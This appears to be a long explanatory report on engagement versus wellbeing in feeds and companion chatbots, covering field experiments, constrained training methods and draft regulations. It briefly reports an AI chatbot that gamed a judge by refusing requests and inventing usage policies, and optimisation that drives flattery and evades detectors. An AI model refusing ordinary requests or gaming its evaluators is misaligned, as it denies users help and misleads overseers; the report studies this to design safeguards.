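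### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform that cares only about people's happiness can still make them worse off, because it infers what they want from what they do. In the paper's model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

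They call p *moreishness* and q *span*. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they consumed after they had had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the value would be negative.

Suppose W is 1 and the feed contains two kinds of item. Explainers have p = 0.1 and v = 3, and clips have p = 0.9 and v = 2. Both have q = 0.75. When a platform mixes the two, the feed's p and v are weighted averages of the values for explainers and clips.

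| Share of clips | Session length (items) | Unwanted items | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 89% | 8.3 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 (users stay away) | 0 | 0 |

As a platform adds clips, sessions double in length while the value of a visit falls almost to nothing. Users abruptly quit just before clips reach 90 per cent. The platform could also have reached an average session of five items by making better explainers, so that people's interest lasted for 4.9 items instead of 4. That would have raised the value of a visit from 7.9 to 9.7. The average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made.

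Moreishness is one of two reasons the most engaging content may not be the most valuable. The other is that content can hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value.

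### What surveys reveal about the feed

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to use surveys to find out which case a platform is in. One is to check whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction. In the example, satisfaction would fall as the share of clips grew, so the check would correctly warn the platform.

The platform can also check whether people rate longer sessions more highly within a single version of the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if span is greater than moreishness and v is more than twice W, the average value of a session keeps rising with its length. If moreishness is greater than span, value falls with length beyond some point. This check is easier because it needs no experiment, but it can mislead because it compares sessions that happened to be long or short within one feed, which gives little information about a different feed. In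 the half-and-half feed, a session of one item is worth 1.5 on average, one of five items 4.4 and one of ten items 10.4. The platform would conclude that long sessions are good for people, although removing the clips would raise the average value of a visit from 5.0 to 7.9.

A third option is to estimate the unwanted items directly, by asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing it with the time they do spend. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising this estimate, since people who never open the app also have no unwanted items.

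In the model, retention shows only whether a visit has positive value to the reflective self, because users come back only if it does. Retention would therefore expose the feed made entirely of clips, but it couldn't distinguish a feed worth 0.1 from one worth 7.9. The model leaves out how past use can change what people want later, so it doesn't cover dependence, where people might return to something that no longer does them any good. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones.

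Some evidence suggests that real people are divided in this way. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to give in to the first kind and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but may have reinforced echo chambers, so a better measure of what people want can still have unwanted effects.

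### Three weeks, three months, two years

If users react to a change on impulse but decide on reflection, over months, whether to keep coming back, early and late results should sometimes disagree. They did in the YouTube and Facebook experiments already described, and in an earlier change at YouTube that Cunningham and colleagues also report.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
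| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone (2012) | Clicks fall | Retention rises |
| YouTube demotes trashy and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's by three months |
| Facebook removes quality terms for some users | Most activity up after one month, impressions by about 0.4% | Activity lower after two years |

In the Facebook experiment, the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. This fits the two-selves explanation, because clickbait attracts a click and then disappoints. It isn't proof, since users might also take months to notice that a feed has changed.

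An ordinary launch test would have been too short in all three cases, but it is unclear how long a test needs to be. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) say in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change. Three months would have been long enough for YouTube, but Facebook's result reversed at some point between one month and two years, and nobody has published when. A company that wants to rely on retention should keep at least some holdouts running for a year or more.

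### Why wellbeing is hard to steer by

Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 6,300 survey answers per group. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, nearly as large as the biggest effect a team can usually expect, so a team that always chose the higher-scoring version would mostly be selecting noise.

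In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking for meaningful interaction with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. In a separate holdback test, the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5 per cent. At Instagram, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general wellbeing.

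The null results are strong evidence that a company can't use average wellbeing to guide its decisions from one launch to the next, but much weaker evidence that its product has no effect on wellbeing. Ranking may matter little to how people's lives go, but these experiments change the feed of one person at a time, so they miss the effects of changing everyone's feed at once and the effects on people who make the content. Averages can also hide concentrated harm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1 per cent change overall may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users.

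### Two field experiments from 2026

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. They used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 American desktop users for six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm promoted constructive posts, and a second also demoted toxic ones. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

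Across all five, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, which is evidence against the idea that any improvement must reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They had registered ten outcomes in advance. If there were no real effects and the ten tests were independent, at least one would reach the 5 per cent significance level about 40 per cent of the time, so the evidence for the effect on hostility depends partly on two earlier experiments with similar results.

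The choice of measure would have decided which algorithm won. The algorithm that added news reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, more than any other, but it also made reported experiences worse by 0.068, the largest decline that Stray and colleagues report. A platform that selected for less polarisation would therefore have launched an algorithm that a platform selecting for user satisfaction would have rejected.

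In the second experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) used a similar extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of 664 users for six weeks. They measured wellbeing with clinical questionnaires for anxiety and depression, which a platform can't easily influence except by affecting people's lives. More surprisingly, hiding the toxic content raised symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Hiding an equal share of posts at random had no such effect.

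Their explanation is that hostile posts also carry news of what friends and political allies are arguing about, and that people felt lonelier without them. Loneliness did rise, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. But the sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. The estimate is also larger than the 0.09 benefit they cite from a study in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the number. The result doesn't directly contradict Stray and colleagues, because only one of their five algorithms demoted toxic posts, and that one didn't hide them.

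Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress that toxic content causes harm, including violence against minorities, so their result doesn't justify leaving it up. But it means that "less toxic", a standard item in an expert rubric, can't be used as a measure of the reader's wellbeing.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the trial of 981 people mentioned earlier. The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured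 loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent, after adjusting for where they started. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk.

The assigned conditions allow firmer conclusions, but the effects were small. With daily time held constant, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5) and 0.03 points lower on loneliness (1 to 4). Compared with free choice, personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points and lowered dependence by 0.06.

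Holding usage time constant also weakens these comparisons. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people using text, so the voice probably made them talk longer. If longer use does harm, the adjustment leaves that harm out of the voice's estimated effect. A company deciding whether to release the voice would want to know the total effect, including the effect of the extra minutes.

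Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether it is better or worse for people than no chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks and so did socialising, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness or dependence in more than 3 million real conversations. It also collected 4,076 survey responses from heavy users of the voice mode and from a random sample of its users. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The two groups' survey answers differed only slightly, but people chose whether to respond. Phang and colleagues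 had checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, so they treat the results as descriptive.

The concentration of dependence in a few users matters more than the average when choosing a measure. If one user in a hundred became severely dependent, scoring 3 points higher on the five-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.03 points. A company that tracks dependence should report how many users score above a threshold as well as the mean.

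### Three positions

Stray's *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (2020) argued for putting measures of wellbeing into the objectives of algorithms and of the teams that build them. The teams matter because Stray expects product managers judged on wellbeing to make design changes that no ranking formula would produce. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* notes that engagement dominates recommendation in practice, even at public-interest organisations such as the BBC. A company that refuses to measure wellbeing because the measures are crude will therefore probably keep optimising something cruder, such as engagement.

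One of Stray's two examples is Facebook, which adopted "well-being" metrics in 2017 but found no gain in wellbeing in its 2018 survey. His other example, YouTube's use of satisfaction surveys from about 2015, is more promising, and Cunningham and colleagues also consider item-level surveys one of the best near-term options. But those surveys measure whether people liked a video, which is a more modest aim than wellbeing. Stray, Halevy and colleagues list better measurement and optimisation for long-term outcomes among the open problems.

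Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, object that there is no agreed definition of wellbeing to measure. They distinguish three kinds of account. On the hedonistic account, wellbeing is feeling good and being free of pain. On the eudaimonic account, it is living well and developing one's capacities. On structural accounts, it depends on conditions such as income, housing and pollution. They cite a review that found 45 versions of the eudaimonic account alone, with 63 different measures. The same person can be doing well on one account and badly on another. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel better but see less of their friends, and may be doing it because there is nowhere affordable nearby to meet them. A platform that picks one account makes a political choice for its users, usually without saying so.

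Docherty and Biega also argue that talk of "time well spent" makes users responsible for controlling themselves and excuses the platform. Their criticism is strongest against a single number presented as wellbeing. It's weaker against a company that says exactly what it measures, such as symptoms of depression, because people who disagree about the good life can mostly agree that depression is bad. The disagreement is a reason to let users and outsiders take part in the choice, as Docherty and Biega recommend, but not a reason to postpone it, because a feed has to put something first.

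The remaining position is to leave wellbeing out of the objective and rule out specific harms. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to raise general wellbeing. Narrow harms are easier to count than wellbeing, and people with different ideas of a good life can agree on many of them.

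Developers' written standards for chatbots take a similar approach. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec discouraging behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid flattery and to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This test is close to Kanwal and Tran's criterion and has the same weakness, since a chatbot can influence what people endorse. Both documents describe how a model should behave, so somebody still has to measure whether its users become isolated or reliant.

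Ruling out harms leaves open what the system should optimise instead, which will usually be retention or some form of approval. Such rules can also backfire. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, a rule against showing toxic posts would have met its own goal, and only the clinical questionnaires showed that users had become more anxious. A company that relies on ruling out harms therefore still needs measures of wellbeing to check its rules. It should keep those measures out of training and launch decisions as far as it can, because questionnaires, like other measures, become less reliable when they are used as targets (Goodhart's law).

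## Writing the constraint

People who disagree about what wellbeing is can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't make its users dependent on it. Turning that agreement into a constraint requires writing it precisely enough that two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

### Eight parts, filled in for a companion chatbot

Suppose a regulator has this label-based rule: "The company must optimise its companion chatbot for users' wellbeing and not for engagement." An effect-based constraint that could replace it has eight parts.

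| Part | Wording for the companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Emotional dependence on the chatbot |
| Measurement | Share of users who average 4 or more on a published five-point questionnaire, which the auditor sends outside the app |
| Population | Every adult who used the chatbot in the first month, including those who later left, with a separate result for people who reported loneliness at sign-up |
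| Baseline | Randomly chosen users who get a fixed reference version, from before any training on ratings or return visits |
| Horizon | Six months of use, with a new test every year |
| Tolerance | At most 1 percentage point above the baseline, at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval |
| Evidence | The auditor assigns the groups and keeps the answers; the company sees only totals |
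| Breach | Within 14 days the company returns users to the last version that passed, and it stops training on ratings until a new version passes |

The company could satisfy the first rule by renaming a metric, but the second requires it to keep dependence close to the baseline, whatever it calls its objective.

The reference version stays fixed because small increases add up. If each release could add one point to the last, ten releases could add ten points without breaching the constraint. The clause about the last version that passed prevents a return to another faulty version, as happened in OpenAI's rollback of April 2025.

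The tolerance also determines who bears the risk of a weak study. If 2 per cent of baseline users are dependent, 5,000 answers per group give a margin of error of about 0.55 points, and a harmless version would pass about 95 per cent of the time. With 500 answers per group, the margin is about 1.7 points, so the company would fail even if it found no difference, which gives it a reason to pay for the larger study. If the regulator instead had to prove a breach, using the lower end of the interval, a version with an observed rise from 2 to 5 per cent would pass in a study with 500 answers per group.

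Six months is too long to wait before each release, so the auditor also needs a quick test, such as measuring how often the chatbot discourages a user from seeing friends in a scripted conversation. The auditor should check every year that the test's results still predict the questionnaire's. The scripts can also include unusual and hostile conversations. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) set separate limits on the probability of violating a constraint in ordinary use and on how much that probability increases under stress.

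### Five forms of constraint

The companion chatbot's constraint caps an attribute, which is one of several possible forms.

| Form | Example | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barring an input | No thumbs-up data in the reward | Using the data is itself the harm, or nothing else can stand in for the input | Correlated inputs carry the same pressure |
| Capping an attribute | Flattery in at most 30 per cent of replies | Someone has named the harm and can measure it | Harms that nobody named |
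| Requiring non-negative covariance with an independent measure | More optimisation must not lower help as outside raters judge it | There is a trusted measure of the goal but no full list of harms | The ratings cost money, and the test gives a direction, not an amount |
| Limiting strength | A maximum KL divergence from the starting model | The harms are unknown | It gives up good changes along with bad ones |
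| Ranking constraints above preferences | Discard replies that encourage self-harm, then choose the best of the rest | No benefit could make up for the harm | Somebody has to judge each reply correctly |

The four-reply chatbot, whose "wellbeing score" averaged the thumbs-up and return rates, shows how much the choice matters. At optimisation strength L = 4, 56 per cent of its replies were flattery, and mean help had fallen from 0.475 before optimisation to 0.42.

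Suppose a regulator bars thumbs-up data, and the company scores replies on return visits alone. At L = 4, flattery makes up 57 per cent of replies and mean help falls slightly, to 0.40. The ban fails because thumbs-up and return rates correlate at 0.96 across the four types of reply. If the engineers deleted the thumbs-up term but left the return rate at half weight, flattery would drop to 41 per cent, but only because they would have halved the pressure. They could restore the pressure by doubling L.

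If the regulator instead caps flattery at 30 per cent, the company can meet the cap by subtracting about 0.28 from the score of every flattering reply. Mean help rises to 0.55, well above its level before optimisation, because most of the replies that replace the flattering ones solve the problem.

A covariance rule would have worked even if nobody had named flattery. The covariance between the score and help turns negative at L = 0.76, so the company would have to stop there or change the score. The number of ratings needed to check this depends on how far the optimisation has gone. At L = 4, about 20 replies would usually be enough to detect the negative covariance if the raters judged help perfectly. At L = 1, just past the turning point, it would take about 3,000. So an auditor can detect serious violations with few ratings, and would need many only for violations that do little harm.

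### How training can enforce a cap

The penalty of 0.28 is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on breaking a constraint that training adjusts until the constraint holds. With a cap of 30 per cent, the company maximises

mean score − KL/L − λ × (share of flattery − 0.30)

For any given λ, the solution is the familiar exponential reweighting, with λ subtracted from the score of flattering replies. The training program then raises λ if flattery is above 30 per cent and lowers it, though never below zero, if flattery is below that. Flattery falls to 47 per cent at λ = 0.1, 37 per cent at 0.2 and 28 per cent at 0.3, so λ settles at about 0.28. This value of λ also measures how much the company gives up by keeping the cap. Loosening the cap by one percentage point would raise the sum of the first two terms of the formula by about 0.0028.

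Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this idea to GPT-2, a small early language model, trained to write the next line of a conversation. They used two rewards, one for wording close to a reference reply and one for matching its intent. As training pushed either reward up, an average of other text-quality measures rose and then fell. They called the reward level at which the average began to fall the *proxy point* and used it as a threshold.

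They then compared several ways of using the thresholds. The two best methods kept the model as close as possible to its starting point. One required each reward to be at least its threshold, and the other required it to equal the threshold. Maximising the rewards under caps did less well, which they attribute to unstable training. Setting the thresholds 10 per cent too high or too low also gave worse results. Multipliers therefore help a developer keep to a limit, but someone still has to find the right limit, and here that required some access to the measure the researchers ultimately cared about.

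Most later work starts from Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. It trains one model to predict which replies people find helpful and another to predict which they find harmful, then maximises the first model's score while keeping the second's average score below a threshold. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) instead maximises safety while requiring a minimum of helpfulness. On its training data, the starting model fell short of the required helpfulness score by 0.24 and the constrained model by 0.0006. The method therefore comes very close to its threshold, but both figures come from the learned scores and don't measure whether the replies helped anyone.

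Safe RLHF has three problems that matter to someone writing a constraint, and the most important is that it limits the average harm score. If 99 replies score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which is within a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The paper's own method doesn't change the model's parameters and applies the trade-off as the model writes its reply.

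Another problem is that the usual mathematical guarantee covers the average of all the versions produced during training, whereas a company ships the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this by updating the multipliers differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces adjustable multipliers, which it calls tedious to tune, with a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm is above the threshold. The remaining problem with Safe RLHF is the amount of training it requires. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that it has to train three models: one for helpfulness, one for harm and the chatbot itself.

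A regulator doesn't need to choose among these methods. The constraint should set the limit and let the company decide how to meet it, since an auditor measures the shipped model whichever method the company uses.

### Limiting strength, and quantilisers

Writing a cap requires naming a harm, but limiting how strongly the system optimises also restrains harms that nobody has thought of. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a penalty on KL divergence the most popular such limit in training on human feedback as of 2026. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty, and calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy.

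Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that optimising less hard restricts an agent's abilities in general, so such limits are unlikely to be worthwhile. It presents training that ignores consequences beyond a short horizon as more promising. The four-reply example supports part of this criticism and suggests that, when the harm is known, it is better to limit that harm than to limit optimisation as a whole. Reducing L from 4 to 1 keeps only 31 per cent of the gain in score and leaves mean help at 0.48, while the cap on flattery keeps 55 per cent of the gain and mean help reaches 0.55.

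*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best achievable gain in a reward under a KL penalty can be written as a covariance over the untrained model's replies, so a developer can calculate beforehand how much proxy score would be lost under a tighter limit. Choosing the best limit is harder. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds how strongly a system should select among its replies before true quality declines. According to Wahi, such tuning needs access to an independent reward signal. Early stopping also needs this signal.

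A *quantiliser* limits strength by ranking the actions in a trusted base distribution by their score and picking at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea and proved that with q = 0.1, a quantiliser's expected cost is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The bound holds because no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

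This guarantee is strong against rare disasters. In an earlier example, one reply in 100,000 exploited a flaw in a reward model, and at L = 4 the exploit appeared in 62 per cent of replies. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would use that exploit in at most one reply in 10,000. A plain KL limit is much weaker here. This quantiliser's KL is 2.3 nats, but another system could stay within 2.3 nats and still use the exploit in about a quarter of its replies.

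Quantilisers do little about bad behaviour that is already common. Flattery makes up a quarter of the four-reply chatbot's output before optimisation. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 raises it to half, the most that q allows, and one with q = 0.25 produces only flattery. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. A chatbot trained on years of user ratings would be a poor source.

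Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on which way the proxy is wrong. It holds if the proxy leaves out possible harms, but if the proxy leaves out possible benefits, either copying the demonstrations or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. In three simulated tasks, quantilisers scored better on the true measure than agents trained to maximise the proxy, but a quantiliser clearly beat simple imitation in only one. MIRI adds that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Long tasks are a concern partly because the factors of 1/q multiply. Over ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

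### Ranking constraints above preferences

With a Lagrange multiplier, a sufficiently useful reply can outweigh the penalty for breaking the constraint. This is the wrong rule for some harms. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a privacy violation, which the helpfulness of the answer should not excuse. The alternative is to remove every reply that breaks the constraint and choose by preference among the rest.

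Adjusting the weights can't always replace a constraint that applies only in some situations. Suppose one reply is warm and full of praise, and another is critical. The first may be right for someone who wants encouragement before a race and wrong for someone who has just decided to stop taking their medication. If the replies' scores for warmth and usefulness are the same in both conversations, any fixed weights will rank the replies the same way both times and get one conversation wrong. The constraint therefore has to include a test for the situations it applies to, and the auditor should check that test separately.

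There may be no acceptable reply left after ranking, so the rule has to name a fallback, such as asking a question or referring the user to a person. The rule also depends on judging individual replies correctly, which is harder than estimating how common they are.

### A fifth type of reply

Caps and rankings control only what they measure. Suppose the chatbot has a fifth type of reply, initially as likely as each of the others, that agrees with the user without praising them. A flattery detector doesn't count this reply, which has a score of 0.80 and a help of 0.25.

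| | Mean help, four types | Mean help, five types |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.475 | 0.43 |
| L = 4, no constraint | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| L = 4, flattery capped at 30% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| L = 1, no cap | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| L = 4, flattery and agreement capped together at 30% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

At L = 4 without a cap, 39 per cent of replies are flattery and 32 per cent are agreement. The cap reduces flattery to 30 per cent, but agreement rises to 36 per cent and becomes the most common reply. The company has complied fully and its dashboard shows less flattery, but users still get less help than they did from the chatbot before optimisation. Here even the crude limit on strength does better than the cap.

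The broader cap in the last row repairs the damage, at least until a sixth type is added, but an auditor would have to know about agreement to write that cap. The covariance test can warn an auditor who doesn't know about it. With the cap in place, the covariance between the penalised score and help falls from +0.010 with four types to −0.017 with five. With five types, a further increase in L would therefore lower mean help even though the cap is holding.

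A constraint's measure is open to exploitation like any other proxy, because optimisation favours whatever scores well while satisfying the measure. This can exploit the measure's mistakes as well as its omissions. In the four-type example, suppose the detector misses one flattering reply in 20 and the company bans all the flattery the detector finds. Undetected flattery then grows from 1.25 per cent of replies before optimisation to 6 per cent at L = 4. The ban is still worth having, because mean help reaches 0.68, but the detector reports no flattery, and the error in that figure grows with L.

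Khattar, Liu and colleagues observed this with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). At each step the robot's model proposed several movements, and a program predicted which would be safe and which would make progress on the task. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into this program, then tried a strict ranking that discarded every movement predicted to be unsafe and chose the most productive of the rest. When the program was wrong about where objects were, the number of decisions with an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidate movements to 161 with 75, because the larger search found more movements that only looked safe.

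The measure still helped. Across all 60 tasks, choosing among 75 candidates with a rule that weighed safety against progress, instead of taking the first candidate, reduced the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent. With a perfect program the share fell to 4.5 per cent, so the errors removed about four fifths of the benefit.

### Protecting the measure, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to *keep a measure out of training and launch decisions*. The company then can't use its most trustworthy measure to improve the product, and it also has to avoid reusing that measure. If a harmful version has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and the company submits 20 such versions, at least one will pass about 64 per cent of the time. Wahi warns that even aggregate results carry information when they repeatedly influence what a developer keeps, and recommends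 a final, untouched dataset. The companion chatbot's constraint should therefore limit the number of attempts per year.

A measure kept out of training gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the measure used in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on scores from a small AI judge and tested it with a larger one. The chatbot did extremely well by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that each request had supposedly broken, and adding a note that its refusal was appropriate. It also won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The small judge had learned from the larger one, so those two were not independent, but GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. For a chatbot trained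 on AI judgements, the protected measure should be of a different kind, such as human ratings or a questionnaire about people's lives, although these are slower and cost more per answer.

*Rotating the tests* means using new conversations, and sometimes new raters, for each audit. Wahi points out that new questions marked by the same judge can reveal memorised answers but not a flaw that affects all of the judge's marking. Rotation also makes results hard to compare from year to year. Auditors can keep some old conversations to link the results, though a company is most likely to have learned from these.

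Wahi also describes an easy check called a *canary*, a test item whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that wrong answer may have seen the answer key, but this shouldn't count as proof, since coincidence or a bug could also produce it. A system that cheats selectively may also avoid the canary.

*Limiting total strength* restrains substitutes that nobody has measured, as the table shows for L = 1. The limit should cover everything that applies pressure, including launch decisions and edits to a chatbot's standing instructions. Wahi reports that one prompt edit raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, without changing the system's precision at finding defects. Limiting the size of each edit wouldn't prevent this, because a short instruction can change behaviour a lot and many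 small edits add up.

This reduces performance, although a softer choice sometimes improves results. When Khattar and colleagues picked candidates at random, weighted towards high scores, violations fell from 9.5 to 7.2 per cent under one type of error. But the best setting differed between types of error, so a developer would need to know which type applied.

The last remedy is to *audit again after each change*. OpenAI's April 2025 update suggests that approving each change separately is not enough. A full audit of every release would cost too much for a product that changes weekly. A workable compromise is to run the quick test on every release, including prompt changes, and repeat the full study once a year or whenever the reward, the training data or the rule for choosing releases changes.

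### When to bar an input instead

A company could fairly object that this is slow and expensive. The companion chatbot's constraint requires 10,000 completed questionnaires, an outside auditor and a reference version that stays in service for years. A ban on thumbs-up data would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check it in an afternoon, before anybody is harmed, and a small firm can comply with it without hiring a statistician.

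This argument is strong where the ban would work. If the harm lies in using the data at all, as when a chatbot's reward depends on users' medical records, a ban addresses the harm itself and there is nothing further to measure. Bans also suit cases where only one route leads to the harm and someone can close it. In Wahi's example, a system under test can't copy the stored answers because it can't read them. A ban is also better than a limit on effects when the effect is irreversible, or so rare that no affordable study would detect it, because people would discover a breach of the limit too late or not at all.

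Between these cases, a ban's effect depends mainly on how well the remaining inputs can replace the banned one. A developer can check this with fairly little effort by scoring a sample of replies with and without the input and comparing how the harmful attribute covaries with each score. In the four-reply example, removing thumbs-up data leaves the covariance with flattery at 0.075, so a developer could have predicted the ban's failure before training a model. When Facebook gave angry reactions zero weight, the remaining inputs evidently did not fully replace them.

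If a regulator has to act before it can measure an effect, a ban on the most suspect input is a reasonable temporary rule, provided it sets a date by which somebody must measure whether the harm has gone down.

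## Laws that forbid a purpose and laws that forbid an effect

Legislators also have to choose between names, inputs and effects, and they need wording a court can apply. Recent laws restrict optimisation in four ways. A *purpose* rule forbids an aim, such as getting people hooked. A *design-feature* rule forbids or requires a part of the product, such as autoplay, regardless of intent. An *output* rule limits what the system may tell or show people, and an *effect* rule limits what happens to them.

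To compare these rules, suppose a company runs a companion chatbot whose stated goal is users' wellbeing. Every two weeks, staff compare two versions and release the one whose users are more likely to return the next day. Nobody has put return visits into the reward or told the chatbot to ask users to come back. After a year, the chatbot is more flattering, and more users depend on it, including some 15-year-olds.

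| Rule | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B, clause (d) | Outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" | Output |
| New York S9051B, clause (k) | Outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails" | Output, tied to a purpose |
| California SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial, and a suicide protocol | Design feature |
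| California SB 1119, default settings | No push notifications, and at most two hours a day | Design feature |
| California SB 1119, conversation | "suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | Output |
| California SB 1119, risk assessment | "Severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child" | Effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour | Purpose or effect |
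| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being" | Effect |
| China's measures on human-like services | Content rules, safety assessments and anti-addiction measures | Mixed |

### New York's twelve features

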